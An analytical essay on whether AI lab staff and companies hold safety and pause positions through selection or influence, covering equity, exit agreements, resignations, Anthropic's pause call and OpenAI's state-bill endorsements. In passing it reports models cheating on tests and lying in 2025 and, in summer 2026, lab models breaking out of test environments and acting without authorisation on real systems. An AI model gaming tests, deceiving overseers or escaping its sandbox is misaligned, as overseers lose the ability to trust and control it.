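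The donations are not independent of the signatures, either. All four OpenAI employees whom Fearn names as donors to Guardrails Alliance had also signed "Pacing the Frontier", as had at least three of the five Anthropic employees who gave to Public First. The two records largely describe the same small group of politically active people, so they are not two separate findings about lab employees.

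Finally, a gift to Bores or Wiener indicates support for transparency laws like those they had written. It does not show whether the donor thinks such laws are enough or wants a halt and sees them as a first step. Leo Gao and Jason Wolfe, both researchers at OpenAI, each gave $7,000 to both candidates. In a comment on the statement, Gao describes a "deadly race" that humanity must slow down to survive. Wolfe, in his comment, asks for more transparency at home and for the ability to coordinate internationally, which he thinks the world may never need to use.

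## Telling selection from influence: who joins, stays at and leaves AI companies

Anthropic's employees signed and donated at a higher rate than OpenAI's, but we can't tell from those records whether they were already worried when Anthropic hired them or became worried because they worked there. The organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider described a general version of the hiring explanation in 1987. In his model, people apply to organisations that seem to suit them (attraction), employers hire the applicants who seem to fit (selection), and employees who turn out not to fit leave (attrition), so colleagues become more alike over time even if none of them changes their mind.

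Schneider used "selection" only for the hiring decision. Here it covers all three steps, because each one sorts people by what they already believe. Influence, by contrast, means that an organisation changes what its people believe or say.

### The same staff by two routes

Selection and influence are hard to tell apart because both can produce a gap in opinion between a lab's staff and everyone else. Suppose that half of a group of 1,000 people think alignment is very hard. A lab is joined by 10% of these pessimists and 40% of the others, so 50 of its 250 staff are pessimists. Wherever they work, 80% of pessimists and 10% of the others support a halt. Supporters then make up 24% of the lab's staff (40 pessimists and 20 others) and 52% of the 750 people outside it (360 pessimists and 30 others). This 28-point gap comes entirely from who joined, since working at the lab changed no one's opinion.

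Now suppose people join at random. The lab starts with 125 pessimists and 125 others, and 45% of its staff support a halt, the same as everywhere else. Over the next few years it persuades 75 of the pessimists that alignment is easier than they thought. That leaves 50 pessimists and 200 others, and support for a halt among staff is again 24%.

| How the lab got its staff | Pessimists at the lab | Other staff | Staff who back a halt | Outsiders who back a halt |
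|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimists rarely join; the lab changes no minds | 50 | 200 | 24% | 52% |
| People join at random; the lab changes 75 minds | 50 | 200 | 24% | 45% |
| As above, but 600 of the 1,000 start as pessimists and the lab changes 100 minds | 50 | 200 | 24% | 52% |

The outsiders' figure differs between the top two rows, but an analyst could use that difference only if they knew the initial number of pessimists. If the influence case started with 600 pessimists instead of 500, its figures would be exactly the same as those for selection. A single snapshot of the staff, however detailed, is therefore consistent with both selection and influence.

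Comparing people who hold the same belief does not separate selection from influence. In every row, 80% of pessimists and 10% of the others support a halt, whether or not they work at the lab. An analyst who matched lab employees with equally pessimistic outsiders would find no difference and conclude that employers don't matter. In the middle row that conclusion would be wrong, because the lab cut its staff's support for a halt from 45% to 24%, entirely by changing what they believed about alignment. Even a survey that recorded everyone's belief, employer and policy position would miss this kind of influence.

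The histories do differ in how many employees were pessimists when they joined, one in five in the top row and one in two in the middle row, so the useful evidence comes from following people as they change jobs. Even then, an unchanged belief can be misleading, because rapid progress in AI has changed many people's views. If a researcher's P(doom) stays at 20% after joining a lab while that of similar people outside goes from 20% to 35%, working at the lab may have kept the researcher's estimate from rising.

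### Before and after a move

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for Anthropic in November 2025, has published an unusually full record of his views on AI risk. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) assigned probabilities to six premises and multiplied them to get a roughly 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. A year later, while still at Open Philanthropy, he raised his estimate to more than 10%, according to *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of his report.

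Carlsmith wrote *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* shortly before he started at Anthropic. In it, he gave a double-digit probability that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future. He wrote that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that spending much of a year on the most promising plan he could find had made him more pessimistic. He thought a wiser world would not let any company, including Anthropic, attempt it with present knowledge. He supported slowing or stopping frontier development, which he calls capability restraint, ideally through enforceable global agreements. But he did not think Anthropic should shut down unilaterally, and he expected to learn and help more from inside.

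When Carlsmith published *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, one reader found that it made a full case against working at Anthropic and then reached the opposite conclusion. Another answered that Carlsmith just weighed the objections differently. Readers also asked why he had not signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed. Carlsmith, who had not yet started work at a lab, replied that he was unsure about requiring strong public support before lifting the ban, and that he might still sign.

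In March 2026, four months into the job, Carlsmith still wanted society to build the means to slow down, as he wrote in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He also wanted it to be illegal for a company to proceed with dangerous AI until a neutral third party had certified that it met clear safety standards. These proposals go well beyond the limited rules that Amodei, his chief executive, had recommended two months earlier.

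The essay also challenges an argument that is convenient for labs, that AI is a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is always the best choice. Carlsmith imagines two countries that could race to build superintelligence. The risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing therefore lowers the risk from 60% to 50% if the rival is rushing, but raises it from 10% to 50% if the rival holds back. Announcing that the rival will never cooperate can also help make that true.

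Carlsmith's essay does dwell on the downsides of restraint. He writes that restraint could concentrate power or help authoritarian states get ahead, and that as people learn more, such downsides might outweigh the benefits even while serious alignment risk remains. The concern about authoritarian states is also Amodei's main reason for not stopping. This might be an early sign of influence, but anyone writing at length about restraint would have to discuss its downsides, and Carlsmith had mentioned the concentration of power before he joined.

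Evan Hubinger's move from MIRI to Anthropic around the start of 2023 was a sharper test. If working at a lab quickly made people optimistic, he should have become less worried about alignment. In late 2025 he published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for his colleagues. He considers most current language models fairly well aligned but the larger problem hard and unsolved, and in September 2026 he was still writing that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence.

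His probability estimates are less useful. His P(doom) was reported second-hand as 80% at about the time of his move, and in 2026 he put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. The later figure is only a minimum and covers only extinction within ten years, so it doesn't show that he has become less worried.

Jan Leike has been optimistic about alignment at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which aimed to build an AI system that could do alignment research as well as a person, and to use it to solve alignment for superintelligence within four years. He explains his optimism in a podcast interview, AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He resigned in May 2024, complaining that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety, and went to Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he says that he first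 set out his optimism in 2022 and has never been more optimistic than now. He still plans to build an automated alignment researcher.

His confidence fell in between. Early in 2025 the newest models were cheating on tests and lying, and he was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it. He then watched Anthropic's models improve over six months on an automated audit, in which one AI system tries to provoke the model into misbehaving and another grades the result. His confidence fell and recovered with the test results, which looks more like learning from evidence than loyalty to his employer. Still, his company designed the audit, and he wrote before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out of their test environments.

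Leike and Hubinger published within about two months of each other, and Hubinger thanked Leike for comments on his draft. Both think today's models are reasonably well aligned and that nobody has solved alignment for superintelligence. But Leike stresses how solvable the problem now looks, while Hubinger stresses how hard it remains. If working at Anthropic pulled its researchers towards one view of alignment difficulty, three years had not been enough to produce agreement.

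Holden Karnofsky's case offers hardly any "before" period to compare with his time at Anthropic. He left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in 2024 and joined Anthropic the next year. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he wrote that he planned to study which AI capabilities might raise the risk of catastrophe, how to spot them early and which protective measures they would require.

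After joining Anthropic, he told an interviewer, speaking for himself, that no capability threshold would make him pause. He said he would stop if an AI system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he couldn't tell what it wanted, his choice would depend on whether a pause would persuade governments and other companies to act or would just get him laughed at. This doesn't conflict with what he wrote at Carnegie, where he was asking when to add protections, not when to halt, though a critic could call it a retreat from thresholds to a standard that rarely requires stopping. His start date at Anthropic is a poor marker of when his interests changed, because he was already married to the company's president.

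Of these four, only Leike clearly became more optimistic about alignment after arriving at Anthropic. The company may have influenced him, though he was already an optimist and credits improvements in the models. None of the four became clearly less willing to restrain AI. This is some evidence against a strong and rapid influence on people like them, but they are far from typical, because all four were known for particular views before they joined and would have been embarrassed to reverse them in public. Carlsmith felt lucky to have published his main opinions before working at an AI company, since he thinks people absorb a good deal from those around them. He also declined to promise that nothing he learned there would bring his views closer to his new colleagues'. A 24-year-old engineer with no published opinions is under less pressure to keep the same views, and has no public record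 with which to compare later ones.

### Equity, vesting and exit agreements

Much of a lab employee's pay is equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to them. Equity vests, or becomes the employee's own, over time, and anyone who leaves early gives up whatever hasn't vested. Coxon told Axios that nothing vests at Anthropic in the first six months. An employee who loses faith in the company shortly before a vesting date has a strong reason to wait, and perhaps to stay quiet until then.

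Even employees who plan to give their shares away have a stake in the company's success, because a lower share price means less money for the charities they support. An Anthropic employee said in the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the company matches donations of equity. For relatively early staff, it adds three dollars for every dollar donated, on up to half of their shares. For later staff, it adds one dollar for every dollar, on up to a quarter. Suppose an early employee has shares worth $1 million and pledges half. The company adds $1.5 million, bringing the total for charities to $2 million. If Anthropic then lost half its value, the employee would lose $250,000 and the charities $1 million.

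Equity has also kept former employees quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned that April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After Vox reported the terms, Altman apologised and OpenAI released most former employees from them.

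Kokotajlo's estimate of the danger barely changed during his two years at OpenAI or when he left. A second-hand record puts his P(doom) at about 65% before he joined, and it was about 70% soon after he left. His trust in the company did change, as did how freely he could talk about it.

In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for whistle-blower protections. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). Only seven of the 13 signatories gave their names. Two years later, more than three-quarters of the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" gave theirs, though that statement criticised no employer and listed executives at the top.

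Anthropic used secret non-disparagement agreements as well. Carlsmith writes that this was wrong, and that the company has since stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones. If ten people leave a company on good terms and ten on bad terms, and all 20 have promised not to criticise it, the public hears only from the contented ones. Keeping the promise secret makes this more misleading, because listeners who don't know about it can't discount the others' silence and will take it for approval.

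Carlsmith agreed on terms for his public writing before he started at Anthropic. The company must approve what he publishes about his work there. He can write freely about everything else if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications team informally updated about AI-related writing he plans. He considers this workable but also expects informal pressure, and says he would leave if he could no longer write as he wanted. The March 2026 essay suggests that the arrangement was still working then.

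### Shares or colleagues

Carlsmith's new job was to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's AI model, Claude, should behave. A reader on LessWrong asked why he felt comfortable taking equity, pointing out that if he ever judged further training unsafe, saying so could cost him a huge sum.

Another Anthropic employee said that equity hardly affected their own decisions. They could not recall ever thinking about their shares when they argued inside the company for something that would cost it money. Someone replied that people are not aware of everything that sways them, so not noticing a bias is poor evidence of not having one. The employee agreed that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it. They thought their judgement was being distorted by their social circle, a secure and prestigious job, reluctance to hurt people's feelings, and the pleasure of being in the know,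 and said equity was a "tiny tiny fraction" of the problem compared with these.

The reply about unnoticed bias is sound, and the bargaining experiments support it, since students who had read about the bias still didn't correct their own guesses. But the reply applies to every influence on the list. If people can't observe their own biases, the employee can't know that shares don't matter or that colleagues matter more.

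If the employee is right, though, much of the criticism of labs has the wrong target. An employee who gave up equity would still have the same friends and work in the same office and city. Friends and colleagues would also influence everyone else in this debate, including people who have never owned a share in a lab. A commenter who still thought Carlsmith should refuse the equity said that AI pessimists also need a plan for the bias that comes from spending time with people who agree with them.

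Vesting dates and share sales could in principle help separate the influence of money from that of colleagues, though nobody seems to have used them this way. An employee who sells all their shares but stays in the job keeps the same colleagues without the financial stake. A retiree who keeps their shares is in the opposite position. If money mattered most, the employee's views should drift away from the company's, and the retiree's should not.

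Commenters also disagreed about whether an employee's shares make a warning more or less believable. One thought a call for caution is more convincing from someone who will lose money if the company listens. Another thought this was true among colleagues, who all know what their shares are worth, but not with the public, because outsiders often assume that talk of extinction is good for business.

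Carlsmith decided to accept the equity, along with the conflict of interest it creates, and to reconsider later. He said he wanted the money partly to give away and partly for his own security, freedom and perhaps raising children. He was unsure what the general rule should be. Paying safety staff entirely in cash would remove one source of bias. Expecting them to forgo equity without compensation would mean a very large pay cut, and might drive away talented people who care about both safety and money, creating another selection effect in which only the most committed apply.

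### Jacob Coxon and the people who resign

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his first vesting date, but he kept his OpenAI equity. The Next Web reported that he left the industry rather than move to a rival.

Making his point this way cost him a lot of money, which is good evidence that he believes his forecast, though it doesn't make the forecast more accurate. Axios notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably vested. His OpenAI shares weaken this evidence only slightly. A warning that damaged only Anthropic might help OpenAI, but he accused both companies of racing recklessly, and rules that slowed the whole industry would probably cost him money.

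Coxon's testimony is more informative than most because he helped to make models more capable. People who work on alignment usually chose the field because they were already worried, so their worry is weak evidence that AI is dangerous. But Coxon has not published what he believed before he joined a lab, so it is unclear whether he became alarmed during his three years of lab work or was alarmed when he started. He told Axios that his breaking point was the combination of models becoming harder to monitor and growing pressure to win.

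He also described something close to influence. He said there is sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China inside the labs, which helps people justify pushing ahead. If so, a lab may affect its employees' policy views mostly through their beliefs about rivals, which a survey about alignment difficulty would not detect. But he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. He complained that the pressure would eventually lead it to do so.

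Those who stayed hardly contradicted Coxon. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement. According to paddo's technology blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to carry on building. So belief in the danger can't by itself explain why Coxon resigned.

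Public resignation statements are a poor sample of opinion inside a lab, because people who leave in protest are much more likely to explain themselves publicly. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 think it is reckless, and 10% of each group leaves in a given year. Half of the 20 departing critics post their reasons, while only 5% of the 80 others post something friendly. That makes ten critical statements and four friendly ones, so 71% of the statements are critical, though critics are only 20% of both the leavers and the staff.

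Attention skews the sample further. According to paddo, Coxon's posts had 169 million views within a week, 28 times as many as Leike's when he left OpenAI. People also resign in protest for reasons other than a belief that alignment is very hard. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over a military contract, and Leike left OpenAI over its priorities while staying optimistic about alignment.

Each departure also changes the group left behind. If 25 of the 50 pessimists in the earlier example resigned, support for a halt among the remaining staff would fall from 24% to 18%, even though nobody had changed their mind. A journalist who surveyed the lab before and after the resignations might well report that its staff were growing complacent.

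Selection and influence are both central to an old argument about whether people worried about AI should work at labs. Ellen (2024) argued in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that they shouldn't, partly because working long hours with people paid by the same company makes it hard to keep one's own judgment about safety. A commenter replied that if worried people refuse the jobs, less worried people will take them. The commenter added that organisations develop shared beliefs, and that a lab where some employees keep saying "this could kill us all" will end up more careful than one where nobody does.

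A lab could influence its staff, as Ellen describes, while they also influence it, as the commenter describes. If the commenter is right, some of the agreement between Anthropic's leaders and employees may have come from employees persuading leaders. The commenter also expected people to take a worried engineer more seriously than a worried safety researcher, whose job is to worry. That may partly explain why Coxon's warning spread so far.

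### From fellowships to labs

Many people now enter AI safety through a fellowship, a few months of paid research under an experienced mentor. Fellows are usually early in their careers and have published little, so an employer's influence should be easiest to see in them. MATS, one of the main programmes, has an initial phase of 12 weeks, pays a $15,000 stipend and had taken 446 fellows in the four years before its summer 2026 round. Its mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as from non-profits and government institutes.

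According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, about 80% of MATS alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. The 80% figure is little help in judging where the graduates' interests lie, because it combines safety researchers at labs with people at non-profits. It could include both a graduate at Google DeepMind and one at a group campaigning for a halt to AI development.

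Few graduates of AI safety fellowships seem to go on to work on AI capabilities. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a 2024 survey of former MATS fellows, three people who had finished the programme said they were working on capabilities, two of them on pretraining at Anthropic. In a rough count of more than 600 people from nine fellowships, about 30 (4.5%) worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. The count relied partly on AI tools and quick personal judgements about each career. It also excludes the safety teams, the most likely destination for people with this training, so the total share working at labs must be higher.

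In a later survey, in 2025, MATS asked alumni what they had gained from the programme. Of the 123 who replied, 32 mentioned research skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer. References and connections are an obvious channel for influence. A fellow whose next job depends on a mentor has reason not to sound extreme if the mentor works at a lab, or complacent if the mentor thinks labs are reckless.

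Selection also happens at every stage. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round of MATS, and roughly 120 received offers. MATS scored applicants to its main research track on research, technical and social skills, and the formula did not include how hard they think alignment is. But people who consider alignment research hopeless, or who see no danger, will rarely apply to spend a summer on it. Mentors then rank the remaining applicants and may favour those who see the problem as they do.

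These ranked lists could support a much better test than any available so far. Each mentor made offers to the applicants at the top and put those below on a waiting list, and the people just above and just below the cutoff were probably similar. A researcher could ask both groups, when they applied and again two years later, where they work, how hard they think alignment is and which policies they support. If getting a fellowship place lowered support for a halt from 40% to 20%, about 80 people in each group would be enough to detect the drop. This test would measure the effect of a fellowship rather than of working at a lab, but a lab could run the same comparison on the people it hired and those it narrowly turned down.

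## Watching companies change their stance

Throughout 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI earned their money largely by selling access to their AI models. During that year, the leaders of both companies began to say that AI development might need to slow down, and each company held back some of its own training. Their financial interests stayed much the same, so those interests can't by themselves explain the change in stance. Shifts like these therefore help test what drives policy positions.

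A company may change its stance because new evidence has changed its leaders' minds, or because its interests have changed, for example when it is about to sell shares to the public. It may also change its stance when only the circumstances have changed. A company that wants as little regulation as possible will oppose a mild bill when the alternative is no law, and support the same bill when the alternative is a harsher one.

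The order of events can rule out some explanations, because a company can't have reacted to something that hadn't happened yet. It also matters what the company lost by changing its stance, and whether its lobbying matched its public statements.

### Anthropic's call for an option to pause

On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted draft papers for a stock market listing. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, a report in which it asked for the option to slow or pause AI development. Two critical accounts, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), discuss the company's safety announcements alongside its fundraising.

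| Date in 2026 | Safety stance | Business |
|---|---|---|
| February | Removes its commitment to pause on its own if safeguards fall short | Raises $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation |
| Late May | | Raises $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation |
| 1 June | | Files confidentially for a listing |
| 4 June | Asks for the option of a coordinated slowdown or pause | |
| 9 June | | Releases two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
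| 26 October | | Files its prospectus publicly |
| 30 November | Says it has delayed training its next model | |

Anthropic's position changed less in June than the headlines suggested. In February its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had defended dropping the pause commitment by saying that unilateral promises made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". In its June report, Anthropic again declined to promise to stop alone, writing that a pause by one lab "accomplishes much less" because it would only change who was in front. But it also wrote that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. This interest in a joint pause was new, and Amodei had dismissed the idea as untenable in January.

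Some of the evidence in the report was newer than Amodei's January essay. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, its model Claude speeds up code that trains a small AI system. Claude made the code about three times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic also had models suggest the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Another copy of Claude rated the model's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 51% of cases for a November 2025 model and 64% for an April 2026 one. This selection of moments favoured the models. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

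So new evidence could have changed minds at Anthropic between January and June, but it was mostly about how fast AI was improving. On alignment, the report says only that the outcome is among its greatest uncertainties once AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic's leaders could have become keener on a pause because they thought less time was left, without changing their beliefs about alignment difficulty.

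Sceptics suspected commercial motives. Fortune (2026) wrote that the timing was "raising some eyebrows". The analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE (2026) that Anthropic was promoting its capabilities to investors, though he thought the productivity gains it reported were probably real. Researchers at Fudan University cite another analyst, Holger Mueller, who asked whether the company wanted to freeze the competition while it was ahead. They also point out that in 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller, Amodei did not sign the open letter calling for a six-month pause.

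The three-day gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic talks about safety so often that some announcements will fall near a financial event by chance. It made at least one notable announcement in each of the first six months of 2026, from Amodei's January essay to the June report. At one announcement a month, a financial event on a random date has about a 23% chance of falling within three days of one (seven days out of 30). Anthropic had four financial events (two funding rounds and two filings) by the end of October. If their dates were random, the chance that at least one would fall within three days of an announcement was about 65%.

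Anthropic gave up almost nothing by making the June call, and this is more informative. It did not offer to slow down alone, and it released its new models five days later. The release didn't contradict the call, since nobody else had agreed to stop, but a company that never intended to slow down could have made the same offer.

If Mueller's suspicion is right, Anthropic should have lost enthusiasm for a freeze if its lead shrank, because the leading company gains most from one. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, and its models went through a difficult period. Yet in early September it wrote that the industry should adopt a verifiable way to coordinate its pace "as soon as possible". A company that is falling behind might also want everyone to slow down so that it can catch up, but if companies both ahead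 and behind have reason to want a slowdown, commercial rank explains very little about which ones support it.

The October prospectus is a better guide to what Anthropic thought investors wanted to hear. If talk of danger raised its valuation, Anthropic should have featured that danger prominently. But Mowshowitz found that the company mentioned existential risk briefly, treated alignment mostly as a routine problem and played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic did tell investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, noted that one listed risk was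 hostility from politicians and regulators over the company's safety views, so Anthropic was presenting its safety stance to investors partly as a liability.

This counts against the marketing explanation, but the company still looks inconsistent. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic makes "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve AI, the core of its business plan and warns that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. In June, the company had given the same development as its reason for wanting a way to slow down.

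### OpenAI and the Illinois bills

OpenAI changed its position on state regulation twice in a few months, in opposite directions. It had mostly lobbied against restrictive bills until it backed Illinois Senate Bill 3444, according to PPC Land. A state senator introduced that bill in February 2026. It would have shielded AI developers from liability for some events that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion of damage. Anthropic supported a different bill, SB 3261, which would have required public safety plans and incident reports. Then in May OpenAI endorsed SB 315, a much stronger bill than SB 3444.

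SB 315 resembles the laws in California and New York but, unlike them, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

New evidence of danger may have contributed to the switch. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades. OpenAI's own agents didn't break out of a test environment until July, too late to have caused the decision in May. In *Intelligence as a Utility*, the newsletter issue that announced the endorsement, OpenAI discussed regulation more than new dangers when explaining its decision. It praised the bill for focusing on the most capable models and for bringing a single national framework closer.

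It is also hard to think of a discovery about AI that would make OpenAI seek protection from liability for mass deaths in April and support compulsory audits in May. Tactics explain this more easily. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the liability shield was unlikely to pass, so OpenAI gave up little by abandoning it. Most of what SB 315 requires was already law in two larger states, and the audits do not begin until 2028.

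But OpenAI broke with others in its industry when it endorsed SB 315. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* reports that three technology trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill because of the audits. OpenAI endorsed it before it passed, when opposing it might still have helped to weaken it.

Pressure from OpenAI's staff may help explain the change. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that employees expressed disappointment about the liability bill, and that the endorsement of SB 315 followed within weeks. An employee said that staff also pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, at a tense meeting in May to clarify the company's links with Leading the Future, the super PAC that Brockman funds. If this pressure worked, worried employees changed OpenAI's stance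 without necessarily changing its leaders' beliefs. Even if the leaders acted purely out of self-interest, because researchers are expensive to replace, the policy would still have reflected what the researchers believed.

Whether OpenAI's lobbying matched its new position depends partly on how independent the super PAC Leading the Future is from the company. OpenAI said on 1 June that it did not direct the super PAC or have insight into its operations. But a month earlier, Nathan Leamer, who runs an affiliated group called Build American AI, told Transformer that OpenAI was one of four entities that funded his project. He later added that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future and OpenAI deny that the company gave any money. OpenAI says that Lehane advised on setting up the super PAC and is no longer involved.

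The groups' later behaviour fits either account. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting* reported that on 28 May Build American AI supported SB 315 but criticised its audit requirement. The group endorsed the bill after it passed. Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act, despite having spent millions of dollars against Bores, who co-wrote it. If OpenAI has influence over these groups, it seems to have used some of it to bring them closer to its new position. Their spending is weak evidence about the company if it has no such influence. But Transformer found that the super PAC kept funding candidates who opposed strict AI rules, and that it also had to satisfy the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who had given it $50 million.

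OpenAI's support for state laws had limits. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, asked other states to copy the three existing laws and warned them against "policy creep" and a patchwork of different rules. He also thought states should leave highly technical safety reviews to federal experts. The same interest in uniform rules could have led OpenAI to resist state laws when there were few and to endorse matching ones once several large states had acted. A better test of its beliefs would be a state bill that goes well beyond the Illinois law, since Lehane's reasoning suggests OpenAI would oppose it.

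Two weeks after Lehane's essay, OpenAI endorsed "Pacing the Frontier". This looks like a larger change, because Altman had earlier dismissed Anthropic's approach to policy as "fear-based marketing". By late July, Axios reported, he was saying that the need to pace AI was a matter of "everyone's interest" and that the breach that month was the first he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI had disclosed the breach a week before the endorsement, so the incident could well have changed his mind, but it also gave the company an urgent reason to look responsible.

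The endorsement alone doesn't show which reason mattered more. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, and a company can easily support a text it helped write. OpenAI had also argued in June that elected governments should decide the pace of AI development, so asking the government for help was not a big change in its position.

### Training pauses after the summer's incidents

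In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI models had acted without authorisation on real computer systems during security tests. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Unlike a signature or an essay, these pauses delayed the products the companies depend on.

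They still fit either explanation. Someone who had thought loss of control unlikely might take it much more seriously after seeing their own company's models behave this way. But a manager who had never thought about extinction would also stop work after such an incident, to find the cause and limit the company's legal exposure. Both companies were reportedly preparing for trillion-dollar listings, and both were under regulatory pressure. Nolan reported that over the previous two months the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks and had delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

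Two details count slightly against the idea that Anthropic was acting mainly for show. It revealed its pause only at the start of September, weeks after the incidents, whereas a company seeking publicity would probably have announced it immediately. In April, before the incidents, it had also begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, called the pauses a good first step but wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify. He thought the companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls.

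OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models again in September, after another security failure. Anthropic's next delay is more useful for this test, because no incident prompted it. At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced new voluntary safety steps, including a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining Anthropic's next model. Anthropic delayed because it had decided to require better alignment and security before starting, according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

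If the delay was real, it set Anthropic back against its rivals. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead. A wish to freeze rivals can't explain the delay, because it bound only Anthropic. The delay also went further than the company's prospectus. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had told investors there, a month earlier, that pacing had to be industry-wide. Investors had limited power to object. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders will together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters after the listing.

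However, outsiders can't see the schedule Anthropic would otherwise have followed. If its computers or data had not been ready until January, the company could have presented an ordinary delay as caution. Anthropic may also have had a political motive. Lotz notes that pressure for new restrictions was building as control of Congress was about to change. In the same essay, Amodei proposed a law that would require steps like those Anthropic was already taking, which would give the company a head start, as it may have had under SB 53.

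One of Amodei's proposals fits this motive badly. In 2025 he had said he would prefer a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, which is what a company operating in every state would normally want. In November he argued that federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Lehane had warned against that in July. Anthropic would have to comply with any stricter state laws that resulted.

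Amodei's account suggests that his beliefs about alignment still limited how far he changed his stance. He wanted to slow down because AI was advancing faster, but he continued to call a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks companies can build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, criticised the part of his position that he had not changed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wrote that making the risk very small would require a slowdown of many years, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. The group therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If those talks failed and China was determined to race, the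 group would want research to resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. This disagreement about alignment difficulty leads directly to different policies, although the two sides also disagree about whether a pause would help negotiations or let authoritarian states win.

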